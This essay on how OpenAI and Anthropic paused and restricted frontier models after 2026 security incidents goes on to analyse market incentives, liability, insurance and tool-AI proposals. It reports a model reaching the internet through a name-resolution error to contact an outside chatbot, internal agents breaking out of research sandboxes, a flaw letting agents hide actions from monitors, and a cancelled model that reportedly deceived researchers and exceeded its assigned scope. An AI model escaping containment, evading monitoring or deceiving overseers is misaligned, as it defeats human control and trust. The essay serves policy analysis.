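Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*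 (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed a broader pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't say how much the delays cost, but it estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

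The second pause began on 20 September. By then, OpenAI had cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training and built a saved copy of the web, which it called an offline world, where they could still learn to browse and use applications. One model connected to the internet through an error in the system that translates website names into addresses, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It used the connection to reach an outside chatbot.

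This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research systems, and they succeeded in several ways. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few outside connections OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. Keeping a model with these skills offline therefore takes constant work, even for the company that built it. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it would keep training offline until better safeguards justified wider access.

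Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

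### Limits on Astra and the cancelled update

When OpenAI released Astra in early September, it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

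This had a commercial cost for OpenAI, because it regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 1 September 2026). But customers could still give Astra shell access through Codex. OpenAI mostly restricted what the model would do with that access rather than restricting the interface, and this approach depends on the refusals and monitors working.

OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, which said the model wasn't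 as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

Both faults are safety problems, but they also make an agent worse to use. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants it to stay within its instructions and report honestly, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The cancellation would be stronger evidence of restraint if customers had badly wanted the model even with these faults.

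OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers got an improved Astra about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended October date. They could use the original Astra in the meantime.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), both the outside and internal evaluations and most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments remained closed until people could review them or Anthropic could install a better monitor.

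The evaluations resumed under new rules. Anthropic now asks outside testers to work in a sealed sandbox without internet access by default, check the sandbox before every evaluation, and stop any run that goes beyond its limits. The company says these rules don't apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

In mid-August, Anthropic seemed less willing to pause than OpenAI, which appeared to be slowing down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading AI company to disclose that it had paused training (Nolan, 2026). The two statements are compatible because Anthropic paused particular training environments without stopping work on a whole model.

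Anthropic took an earlier step that affected products more directly. In April, it made security a company-wide priority and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams paused work on most new features and new places to use Claude. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company delaying customer features for security. It did so because it was using more agents internally and thought its models had become a target for well-resourced attackers. The incidents didn't cause the delay, and Anthropic didn't know about the April breach at the time.

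### What customers could use in the same months

| Restriction | Who lost access, and for how long | Public products in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Researchers: two weeks for reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and until 28 August for the largest run | ChatGPT Work, launched in July, was on every plan in its desktop version |
| Anthropic's paused evaluations and training | Researchers and outside testers: several weeks, longer for some environments | Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on most plans |
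| Limits on Astra's advanced cyber functions | Most customers, from launch, with wider defensive access to follow | Astra's other functions, including coding in Codex |
| OpenAI's September pause | Researchers: 11 days | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Everyone: OpenAI never released it | The original Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| No live internet in OpenAI's frontier training | Models in training, with no end date | Dots, agents that browse live websites, and later ChatGPT Wallet |

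OpenAI clearly restricted its newest models while giving customers more ways to use its released ones. By Gangwar's dating, it launched Sol and Luna during the September pause. The evidence about Anthropic is weaker because auto mode, which became the default in the same month as the training pause, didn't give the agent new tools.

The companies had probably planned most of these launches well in advance, so the timing doesn't prove that they ignored the incidents. ChatGPT Wallet also required approval for every purchase, so wider access did not always mean fewer checks.

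OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for treating research and products differently. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly assigns sandboxes to the research stage, and protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour to public release. OpenAI later tested its product safeguards against the Hugging Face attack and concluded that they would have prevented it.

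That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew how the attack worked. Released models are also exposed to far more people, websites and planted instructions than a model in a laboratory.

### Where companies could afford restrictions

Cutting off a model's internet access can be workable in research but very damaging to a product. OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model can learn to fill a cart from a saved copy of a shop's website, but a shopping agent without live access would be useless because it couldn't buy the customer's headphones.

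Customers also don't see most research restrictions. A two-week training pause may delay a later model, but it doesn't make anyone's current subscription worse. Holding back an update is less visible than withdrawing a feature people use every day, and the advanced cyber functions mattered mainly to specialists. Companies seem able to bear restrictions that delay future access or affect few customers, but they tried much less often to remove access that many people already had.

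The pauses are still good evidence that companies can show restraint while competing. OpenAI interrupted important training twice and cancelled a model expected within weeks, while competing with Anthropic for business customers. It announced the first pause without any public assurance that Anthropic was pausing anything. The delays and extra monitoring used money and computing power that could have gone into new models.

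The two pauses with known dates lasted only 25 days in total, and OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to resume. A short pause can still be meaningful, since engineers can fix a specific fault in two weeks. But after fixing the faults, the companies continued to expand agents' access.

OpenAI had done the same with an earlier model designed to work alone for very long periods. After seeing unwanted behaviour in limited internal use, it paused access, added tests and safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. This is what a careful company should do if the safeguards work. It also means that access usually returns after an incident, under changed conditions.

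The November launch supports the more pessimistic reading. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both reached the Critical cyber level. In August, the possibility that one model had reached that level had stopped some internal work. A little over three months later, OpenAI was selling two such models, one of them for everyday tasks. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both were available in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and that Astra's standard prices for developers had fallen by 20%.

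OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests before the release, so it wasn't offering customers the unprotected models from the July tests. These safeguards may fully justify the release. But the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg noted, so commercial pressure plausibly affected how long OpenAI was willing to wait.

On balance, the incidents slowed research more than they slowed the spread of access to customers. It remains unclear what a company would do if a product on sale caused similar damage and pausing it would interrupt millions of people's work. Astra's monitoring gives a small indication. It can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user reviews the action, and it stops the task altogether for developers who connect to the model directly. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work,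 and said before the model's release that it planned to adjust the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

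## When can a restricted product survive in the market?

OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict their research systems for a few weeks because most customers lost nothing they were already using. A company that sells a restricted product has to keep it restricted for years while its rivals offer more. Whether it can afford that depends on how many sales the restriction costs, how much harm wider access causes, and who pays for that harm.

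### A model with two sellers

A simple model shows how these things interact. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

Two companies sell similar AI agents, and each chooses whether to give its agent restricted or wide access. A restricted product earns 100. A product with wide access earns 130, because customers pay more for it, but it causes 60 of expected harm, such as deleted files and stolen data. The seller bears a share k of that harm through compensation, refunds or lost reputation, and other people bear the rest. If only one company widens access, it gains 40% more customers and its rival loses 40%.

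| Seller's share of the harm | Both restrict | Only one widens | Both widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any k | 100 each | 1.4(130 − 60k) for the widener, 60 for its rival | 130 − 60k each |
| k = 0.5 | 100 each | 140 and 60 | 100 each |
| k = 0.8 | 100 each | 115 and 60 | 82 each |
| k = 1 | 100 each | 98 and 60 | 70 each |

Suppose sellers bear half the harm. If its rival restricts access, a company earns 140 by widening access and 100 by restricting it. If its rival widens access, the company earns 100 by doing the same and 60 by restricting it. Widening earns more whatever the rival does, so both companies end up selling wide access. Once all the harm is counted, each product yields 70 instead of 100.

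In this case the sellers would have no financial reason to ask for a rule or an agreement, because each still earns 100 and other people bear the remaining harm. At k = 0.8 they would have one, since each earns 82 when both widen and 100 when both restrict. But either could earn about 115 by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it.

With full liability (k = 1), a company that widens access alone earns 98, slightly less than the 100 it earns by restricting, so a restricted market stays restricted. But if both companies have already widened access, each earns 70, and one that returned to restricting alone would earn only 60, so full liability does not restore a restricted market. The companies could restore it by returning together, and neither would then gain by widening access again. Larger penalties could also restore it, but in this example they would have to exceed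 about 1.17 times the harm.

Most large sellers have already widened shell and browser access, so full liability might come too late to bring restricted versions back. It could have more effect on consumer payments, where OpenAI and Meta still check each purchase.

The result assumes that wide access does more harm than good. If wide access caused only 20 of harm, each product would yield 110 after all costs, and there would be little reason to want the restricted version to survive. The model includes what sellers earn but leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay.

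It also leaves out intermediate choices, such as wide access inside a sandbox, and selling different versions to different customers. It doesn't include new entrants or free programs like OpenClaw, which has no seller with revenue to pay damages. It treats the harm as known, but real companies and customers mostly have to guess.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a related problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

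Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity, a measure of how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

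s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

With two teams, and μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half as much enmity, it falls to zero.

Losing 40% of one's customers to a rival has a similar effect to enmity, because it penalizes being more cautious than the other side. Armstrong and colleagues also find that bearing the harm isn't enough to make competitors careful. A disaster wipes out everything the winner would have gained, yet teams still cut safety because they also dislike losing. For the same reason, once both sellers in the two-company model offer wide access, they keep it even under full liability.

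Only one team can win the race, but AI companies can share a market for years and change their products as they go. The history of AI agents therefore resembles the researchers' "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, more than it resembles a single choice between restricted and wide access.

The race is riskier when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. AI companies can test each other's products on launch day, so their situation is probably closer to full knowledge than to ignorance.

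A company well ahead of its rivals can therefore be more cautious. Anthropic initially offered its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. In June 2026 it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). This restricted who could use the model, which is different from restricting what it could do on their computers. Anthropic may also have lost relatively little business while few other models were as capable, but rivals tend to catch up.

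### When restriction costs little usefulness

Suppose wide access earns only 105, and a seller that widens access alone takes only 10% of its rival's customers. If sellers still bear half of the 60 in harm, a seller whose rival restricts access earns 1.1 × (105 − 30), or 82.5, by widening and 100 by restricting. If the rival has widened access, the seller earns 75 by widening and 90 by restricting. Restricting is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does, even without a new law.

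Some real products come close to this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and agent startups, reports that agents that deal with people outside a company tend to have narrow jobs and strict limits. One kind turns submitted documents into structured records. Another answers customers' questions by following a handbook and looking up sources, and refuses to answer if it finds none.

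A shell would add very little to either product. Startups are more willing to take risks than banks, but most of the agent startups these researchers knew of also supplied tightly scoped agents. This is good evidence that restricted products can sell, though it is imprecise because the researchers thank only ten people for the consultations and give no sales figures.

Even a buyer who doesn't care about safety has commercial reasons to choose a specialised agent. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general agents from "vertical" ones, which work in one field, such as tax filing or travel. Vertical agents give up breadth for better performance, closer connections to that field's software, and safeguards designed for it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the most powerful general models cost too much for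 most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if general models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less.

But a specialised agent can have broad access. A travel agent that books flights needs a way to pay, and a coding agent needs a shell even if it writes only accounting software. Limiting a product to one subject protects people only if the work also requires few kinds of action.

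A restricted product is much harder to sell when the customers are programmers, some of whom won't even accept Codex's sandbox. A seller that offered programmers only written advice would probably lose most of them, whatever its safety record.

### When buyers bear the harm and can see it

A restricted product can also survive if customers take the harm into account when they choose. If they knew they would bear the full harm of 60, the wide product would be worth 70 to them and the restricted one 100, so they would move towards the restricted seller.

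A restricted product seems most likely to survive when businesses buy agents to speak to their own customers. If a bank's agent gives someone else's account details to a caller, the bank will have to answer to the customer, the press and its regulator. Reid and colleagues find that companies set strict limits on outward-facing agents partly because of these risks. Consumers who install OpenClaw don't need a compliance department's approval. Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, which makes sense if those buyers want to review a change in risk before accepting it.

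The same businesses often accept much wider access inside the company. They use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whose results staff or automated tests can check. Business buyers therefore seem to prefer restricted agents mainly where a mistake would reach a customer before anyone could catch it.

Companies may also restrict agents because less restricted ones don't work well enough, rather than out of caution. Reid and colleagues say that it isn't yet clear what a highly autonomous agent could usefully do in an outward-facing role, and that current agents are still unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. If that is the main reason for the restrictions, they will weaken as the models improve. A better test would be whether a bank kept its limits after a competitor had run a less restricted agent for a year without serious trouble.

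Ordinary consumers also bear some of the harm, but they can't easily predict it. A person can't work out from a general warning, like the ones OpenClaw's users received, how likely they are to lose their files. Many will use an agent for months without trouble and reasonably conclude that it is safe for them.

Even a perfectly informed buyer has little financial reason to avoid harm to strangers. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the harm fell on a third party rather than on OpenAI or a customer who had chosen a risky product. If agents in commercial use caused similar harm, their buyers might regret it but lose no money.

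*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that the company providing an agent register a set of promises, each stating that the agent will not break a particular rule. It suggests that providers might adopt the scheme to show that their agents are trustworthy, perhaps before a customer agrees to buy. The promises would make products' limits easier to compare, and one such as "this agent never sends money to a new recipient" would be far more useful to a buyer than a general claim to be safe. But a company could promise good behaviour while giving the agent every tool available, so the scheme limits access only if the promises specifically restrict it.

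### When a gatekeeper can refuse

A company gains nothing by giving its agent wider access if someone else can stop the agent from using it. In the model, the company would then get neither the extra 30 in revenue nor its rival's customers. Card networks can block agents' payments to some extent, and Amazon has blocked shopping agents.

A gatekeeper has to control something the agent needs. A shell on someone's own computer has no such gatekeeper, although an employer may be able to restrict a work laptop. Websites have partial control over agents that use browsers, because they can block only the agents they recognise.

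Gatekeepers also have their own interests. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some platforms may eventually block outside agents and make people use the platform's own. That agent may work very well on the site but still steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. Restriction would then survive without necessarily making anyone safer. A gatekeeper helps most when it loses more money as the harm grows, as a card issuer does when it has to refund fraud.

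### Can liability raise the seller's share?

Liability law is meant to raise k by making companies pay for harm they cause, but how far it does so for AI agents is uncertain. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two grounds for liability that legal scholars have suggested. Under product liability, a developer could have to compensate people harmed by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court could take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. The paper notes that courts have no established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents.

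The second route would work differently in the model. At k = 0.5, a company that widens alone earns 40 more than it would by restricting. If a court reliably took that 40, the company would have no reason to widen, even if nobody could measure the harm precisely. In practice a court would have to decide which profits were unjust, and most of the revenue from a useful agent plainly isn't unjust.

Shahidi and colleagues consider the European Union's product liability directive the most advanced attempt to deal with these questions, because it explicitly covers software and later updates. People still disagree about whether a company should pay only when it has been careless or whenever its agent causes harm. The directive requires compensation for certain kinds of damage, but it doesn't require anyone to remove an agent's shell access.

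*The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that if an agent's creator or operator bore full liability, they would keep tight control of the agent to reduce their exposure, which would limit what it could do. The paper treats this as a drawback because it advocates letting agents act independently in an economy of their own. It recommends starting with full liability and gradually shifting to insurance and to collateral posted by the agents. For someone who wants restricted products to survive, tight control would be the main benefit of full liability.

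A company could also respond to liability by keeping access wide and spending more on monitoring, which would be a good outcome if the monitoring worked. Liability only gives the company a reason to reduce harm, and withholding access is one of several ways to do that.

Very large losses are a further problem because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the model's 60 of expected harm comes from a 1% chance of losing 6,000. If the seller has only 1,500, its expected payment is 15, so k is 0.25 in practice even if the law sets it at 1.

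Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI estimate the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These companies could pay many ordinary claims, but one major incident might exceed their reserves, so liability gives them the weakest incentive to prevent the rare disasters that worry safety researchers most.

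### What insurance adds

Insurance could make access more expensive to offer. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests charging more to insure agents that act more independently in sensitive areas, unless their makers add safety mechanisms. The aim is for insurers to encourage safer agents, as car insurers did when they pushed for airbags. Regulators could require minimum cover, so that every seller would pay for part of its risk in advance.

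To charge less for restricted agents, insurers have to know how much access changes the risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes this as converting an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure into expected losses. Insurers have decades of data on car accidents, but nobody has comparable data on agents that run shell commands. An insurer that can't distinguish a sandboxed agent from one with full access will charge about the same for both, so careful customers will subsidise careless ones.

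Insurers' first response has mostly been to withdraw coverage. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that a standards body has written clauses excluding injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business that knows its policy has such an exclusion should choose agents more carefully, because it would have to pay for more of the harm itself.

Specialist insurance exists, but the amount of cover available is small compared with the risk. Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much isn't available anywhere.

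More insurance could encourage businesses to give agents wider access. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval or misdirects a transaction, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A shop owner who had hesitated to let an agent pay suppliers might agree if an insurer covered its mistakes. That is reasonable for the shop, but it reduces the owner's reason to choose a restricted product unless the premium depends on what the agent can do.

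Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, plans to tie insurance more directly to limits on what agents can do. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to monitor every agent a business runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then have a strong reason to block dangerous commands. It had only just raised $10 million in October 2026, so it is far too early to know whether the plan works or how much access its customers will give up.

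When an agent harms a stranger, the victim's insurer may pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The policy of the company operating the agent may not cover its liability to the victim. Unless the victim's insurer recovers the money from that company, the seller bears little of the cost.

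### Do any current rules limit access?

A rule that binds every rival removes the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor. In the model, each company then has 100, whatever the value of k. Few current rules or proposals do this for agents.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring restrictions on agents. Once its duties for high-risk uses apply, people will have to be able to oversee and override or stop systems used in areas such as hiring and credit decisions. That can prevent a company from leaving certain decisions entirely to an agent. But having a shell or a payment card doesn't by itself make a general coding or shopping agent high-risk. For the most capable general models, the Act requires testing, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents.

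California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. These disclosures may reveal that a company is careless, which could affect its sales and any later lawsuit, but neither law prohibits the company from selling agents with wide access.

The federal government has relied on voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still asked the White House to publish the framework behind the order. Early testing could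 uncover a dangerous ability, but a voluntary process can't require a company to withhold anything.

The White House accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company decides what to promise about access, and an auditor could then check whether it has kept those promises.

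| Rule or proposal | Does it limit what an agent can do? |
|---|---|
| Liability | Indirectly. Companies pay after harm, and may restrict access to avoid it. |
| Insurance | Only if the insurer makes limits a condition of cover or charges more for wide access. |
| EU AI Act | In part. It requires human oversight for high-risk uses, and otherwise mainly testing and reports. |
| California and New York laws | No. They require safety plans and incident reports. |
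| US executive order of June 2026 | No. It encourages testing before release. |
| White House accord | No general limit. It covers internal controls and audits. |
| Amodei's proposals | Not directly. They cover evaluation and the pace of development. |

### Agreements between rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

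These proposals concern how fast models become more capable, so a company could follow them and still give its existing model payment access. Slower progress might help restricted products indirectly, if wide access becomes more valuable as models improve. It would also give companies time to develop safeguards. Elon Musk's reply to Amodei was more relevant to access. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public products, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

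Outside evaluators could still make an agreement on access more credible. At k = 0.8, both sellers in the model want a restricted market, but each would profit from breaking the agreement. An outside evaluator placed in each company could report a product that was about to break it, but someone else would have to penalize the seller.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits chose Anthropic for a responsible practice and told its rivals so, the rivals became much more interested in that practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the model, that effect would lower the share of customers a restricted seller loses below 40%. But his main evidence is his own account of hiring, and a practice that attracts researchers may not attract customers if it makes the product less useful.

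An agreement among sellers also looks a lot like a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would favour large companies because small ones couldn't meet the requirements. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of them. The model gives the cartel objection some support. At k = 0.8, an agreement to restrict raises each seller's earnings from 82 to 100, so a company could sincerely want less harm and also profit from the rule. Some customers would lose features they value.

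Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly at the suggestion of a company he considers to be winning. His objection seems right for access rules too. Sellers at k = 0.5 have no financial reason to want a restriction that would prevent a great deal of harm to others, so it would be a mistake to wait for them to propose one. Amodei himself says that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support, and the magazine quotes him as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers unwilling companies.

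Political support is uncertain. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Chinese critics called the idea a "Cold War playbook". A national rule on what agents may do would be a smaller request than a worldwide limit on progress, since it could apply to any company selling in that country. But it would be hard to enforce against someone who installs a free agent on their own computer. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments need to prepare for cooperation before they urgently need it. Early preparation also has a commercial advantage for restricted products, because keeping a limit that every seller still observes is easier than getting them all to withdraw a popular feature.

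Tomašev and colleagues describe possible stricter limits for a future market of interacting agents. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways instead of browsing the web directly, and a person would verify code execution, payments and messages before they affected the outside world. Verifying code execution would bring back the prompts that Claude Code users stopped reading. Requiring approval for payments to new recipients would bother users much less, and a seller that already required it would no longer risk losing customers to one that didn't.

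## What does the pressure mean for proposals to build only tool AI?

Karnofsky's tool mode left out only the step in which a program carries out its own advice. Companies have since added that step to many products, and researchers who still argue for tool AI have looked for limits that are harder to remove.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three properties that make a system an agent, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes and working towards them) and intelligence. They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A developer can therefore put a limit in three places:

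- At the interface, by restricting what the system may touch, for example by giving it no shell.
- In training, by not teaching it to pursue goals.
- In competence, by restricting what it can do at all. A chess program can't write malware, whatever someone connects it to.

### Who controls the code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) put their limit mostly at the interface. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the first level, a program prints the model's output. At the second, the model picks between paths a programmer wrote; at the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

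They oppose only the top level, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to do so that nobody planned for.

The researchers examined 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They also found benefits from greater autonomy, but no clear benefit from full autonomy. Their evidence consists of product marketing, industry surveys and earlier research, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgement rather than a measured accident rate.

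The paper's rule would allow an agent that works from a fixed list of tools, even if one of them makes payments. It would probably also allow a coding agent confined to a sandbox, since the sandbox is a predefined constraint. OpenClaw, which can change its own code, clearly belongs at the top level when it has full system access. It became popular within a year of the paper's publication.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that humans should keep some control even over AGI, in reply to people who want it to be fully autonomous for its scientific and economic benefits. They don't answer the objection that a semi-autonomous product would lose customers to a fully autonomous one. They recommend clear labels for levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override an agent, and better methods of checking that it stays within its limits. These measures would help careful buyers but wouldn't stop companies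 from selling agents carelessly.

### A system trained only to explain and predict

Bengio and colleagues put their main limit in training. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and are short:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

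An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely the answer is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

A scientist might ask the system how likely a compound is to lower blood pressure. If two equally good theories put the chance at 10% and 50%, the system should answer 30% instead of confidently picking one. It learns from a fixed set of data, gets no reward for what happens after it answers, and keeps no memory between questions. By contrast, developers usually train chatbots with human feedback, which the researchers say gives the chatbots goals.

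The preference for short theories is also meant to keep out hidden goals. A theory that needed 10 extra bits to encode a hidden goal would start with about a thousandth of the weight of the same theory without one.

Even if this works, a system that only predicts may affect the world. A prediction about an election, for example, can change how people vote. The researchers suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. They also say nobody has yet shown that their methods for generating theories work at the scale of leading AI models.

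They argue that only global coordination can stop companies and countries from racing towards more autonomous systems, and they hope a safer system with many of the same benefits will make an agreement easier to reach. This is more modest than claiming that Scientist AI would beat agents in an open market. In the earlier model of two sellers, Scientist AI would narrow the earnings gap between the restricted product and the one with wide access, which can make restriction the more profitable choice.

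### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes limits on AI systems that combine high autonomy, the ability to work across many fields, and performance that matches or exceeds that of human experts. He considers systems with all three properties the most dangerous. A system that lacks one can still count as tool AI in his sense, though he thinks systems with two need careful management. His definition is wider than the usual one because it includes some agents, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable.

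Aguirre accepts much of the commercial argument for agents. He says AI companies expect that individuals won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but that employers will pay that much to replace those individuals' labour. Since no company can easily stop alone, he wants governments to restrain companies and agree to restrain one another.

He proposes capping the total computation that goes into any model's output, including training, at 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which a model runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Governments could enforce these caps partly through the chips, because very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them.

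He would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe. Tool AI would then be cheaper to sell, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer it.

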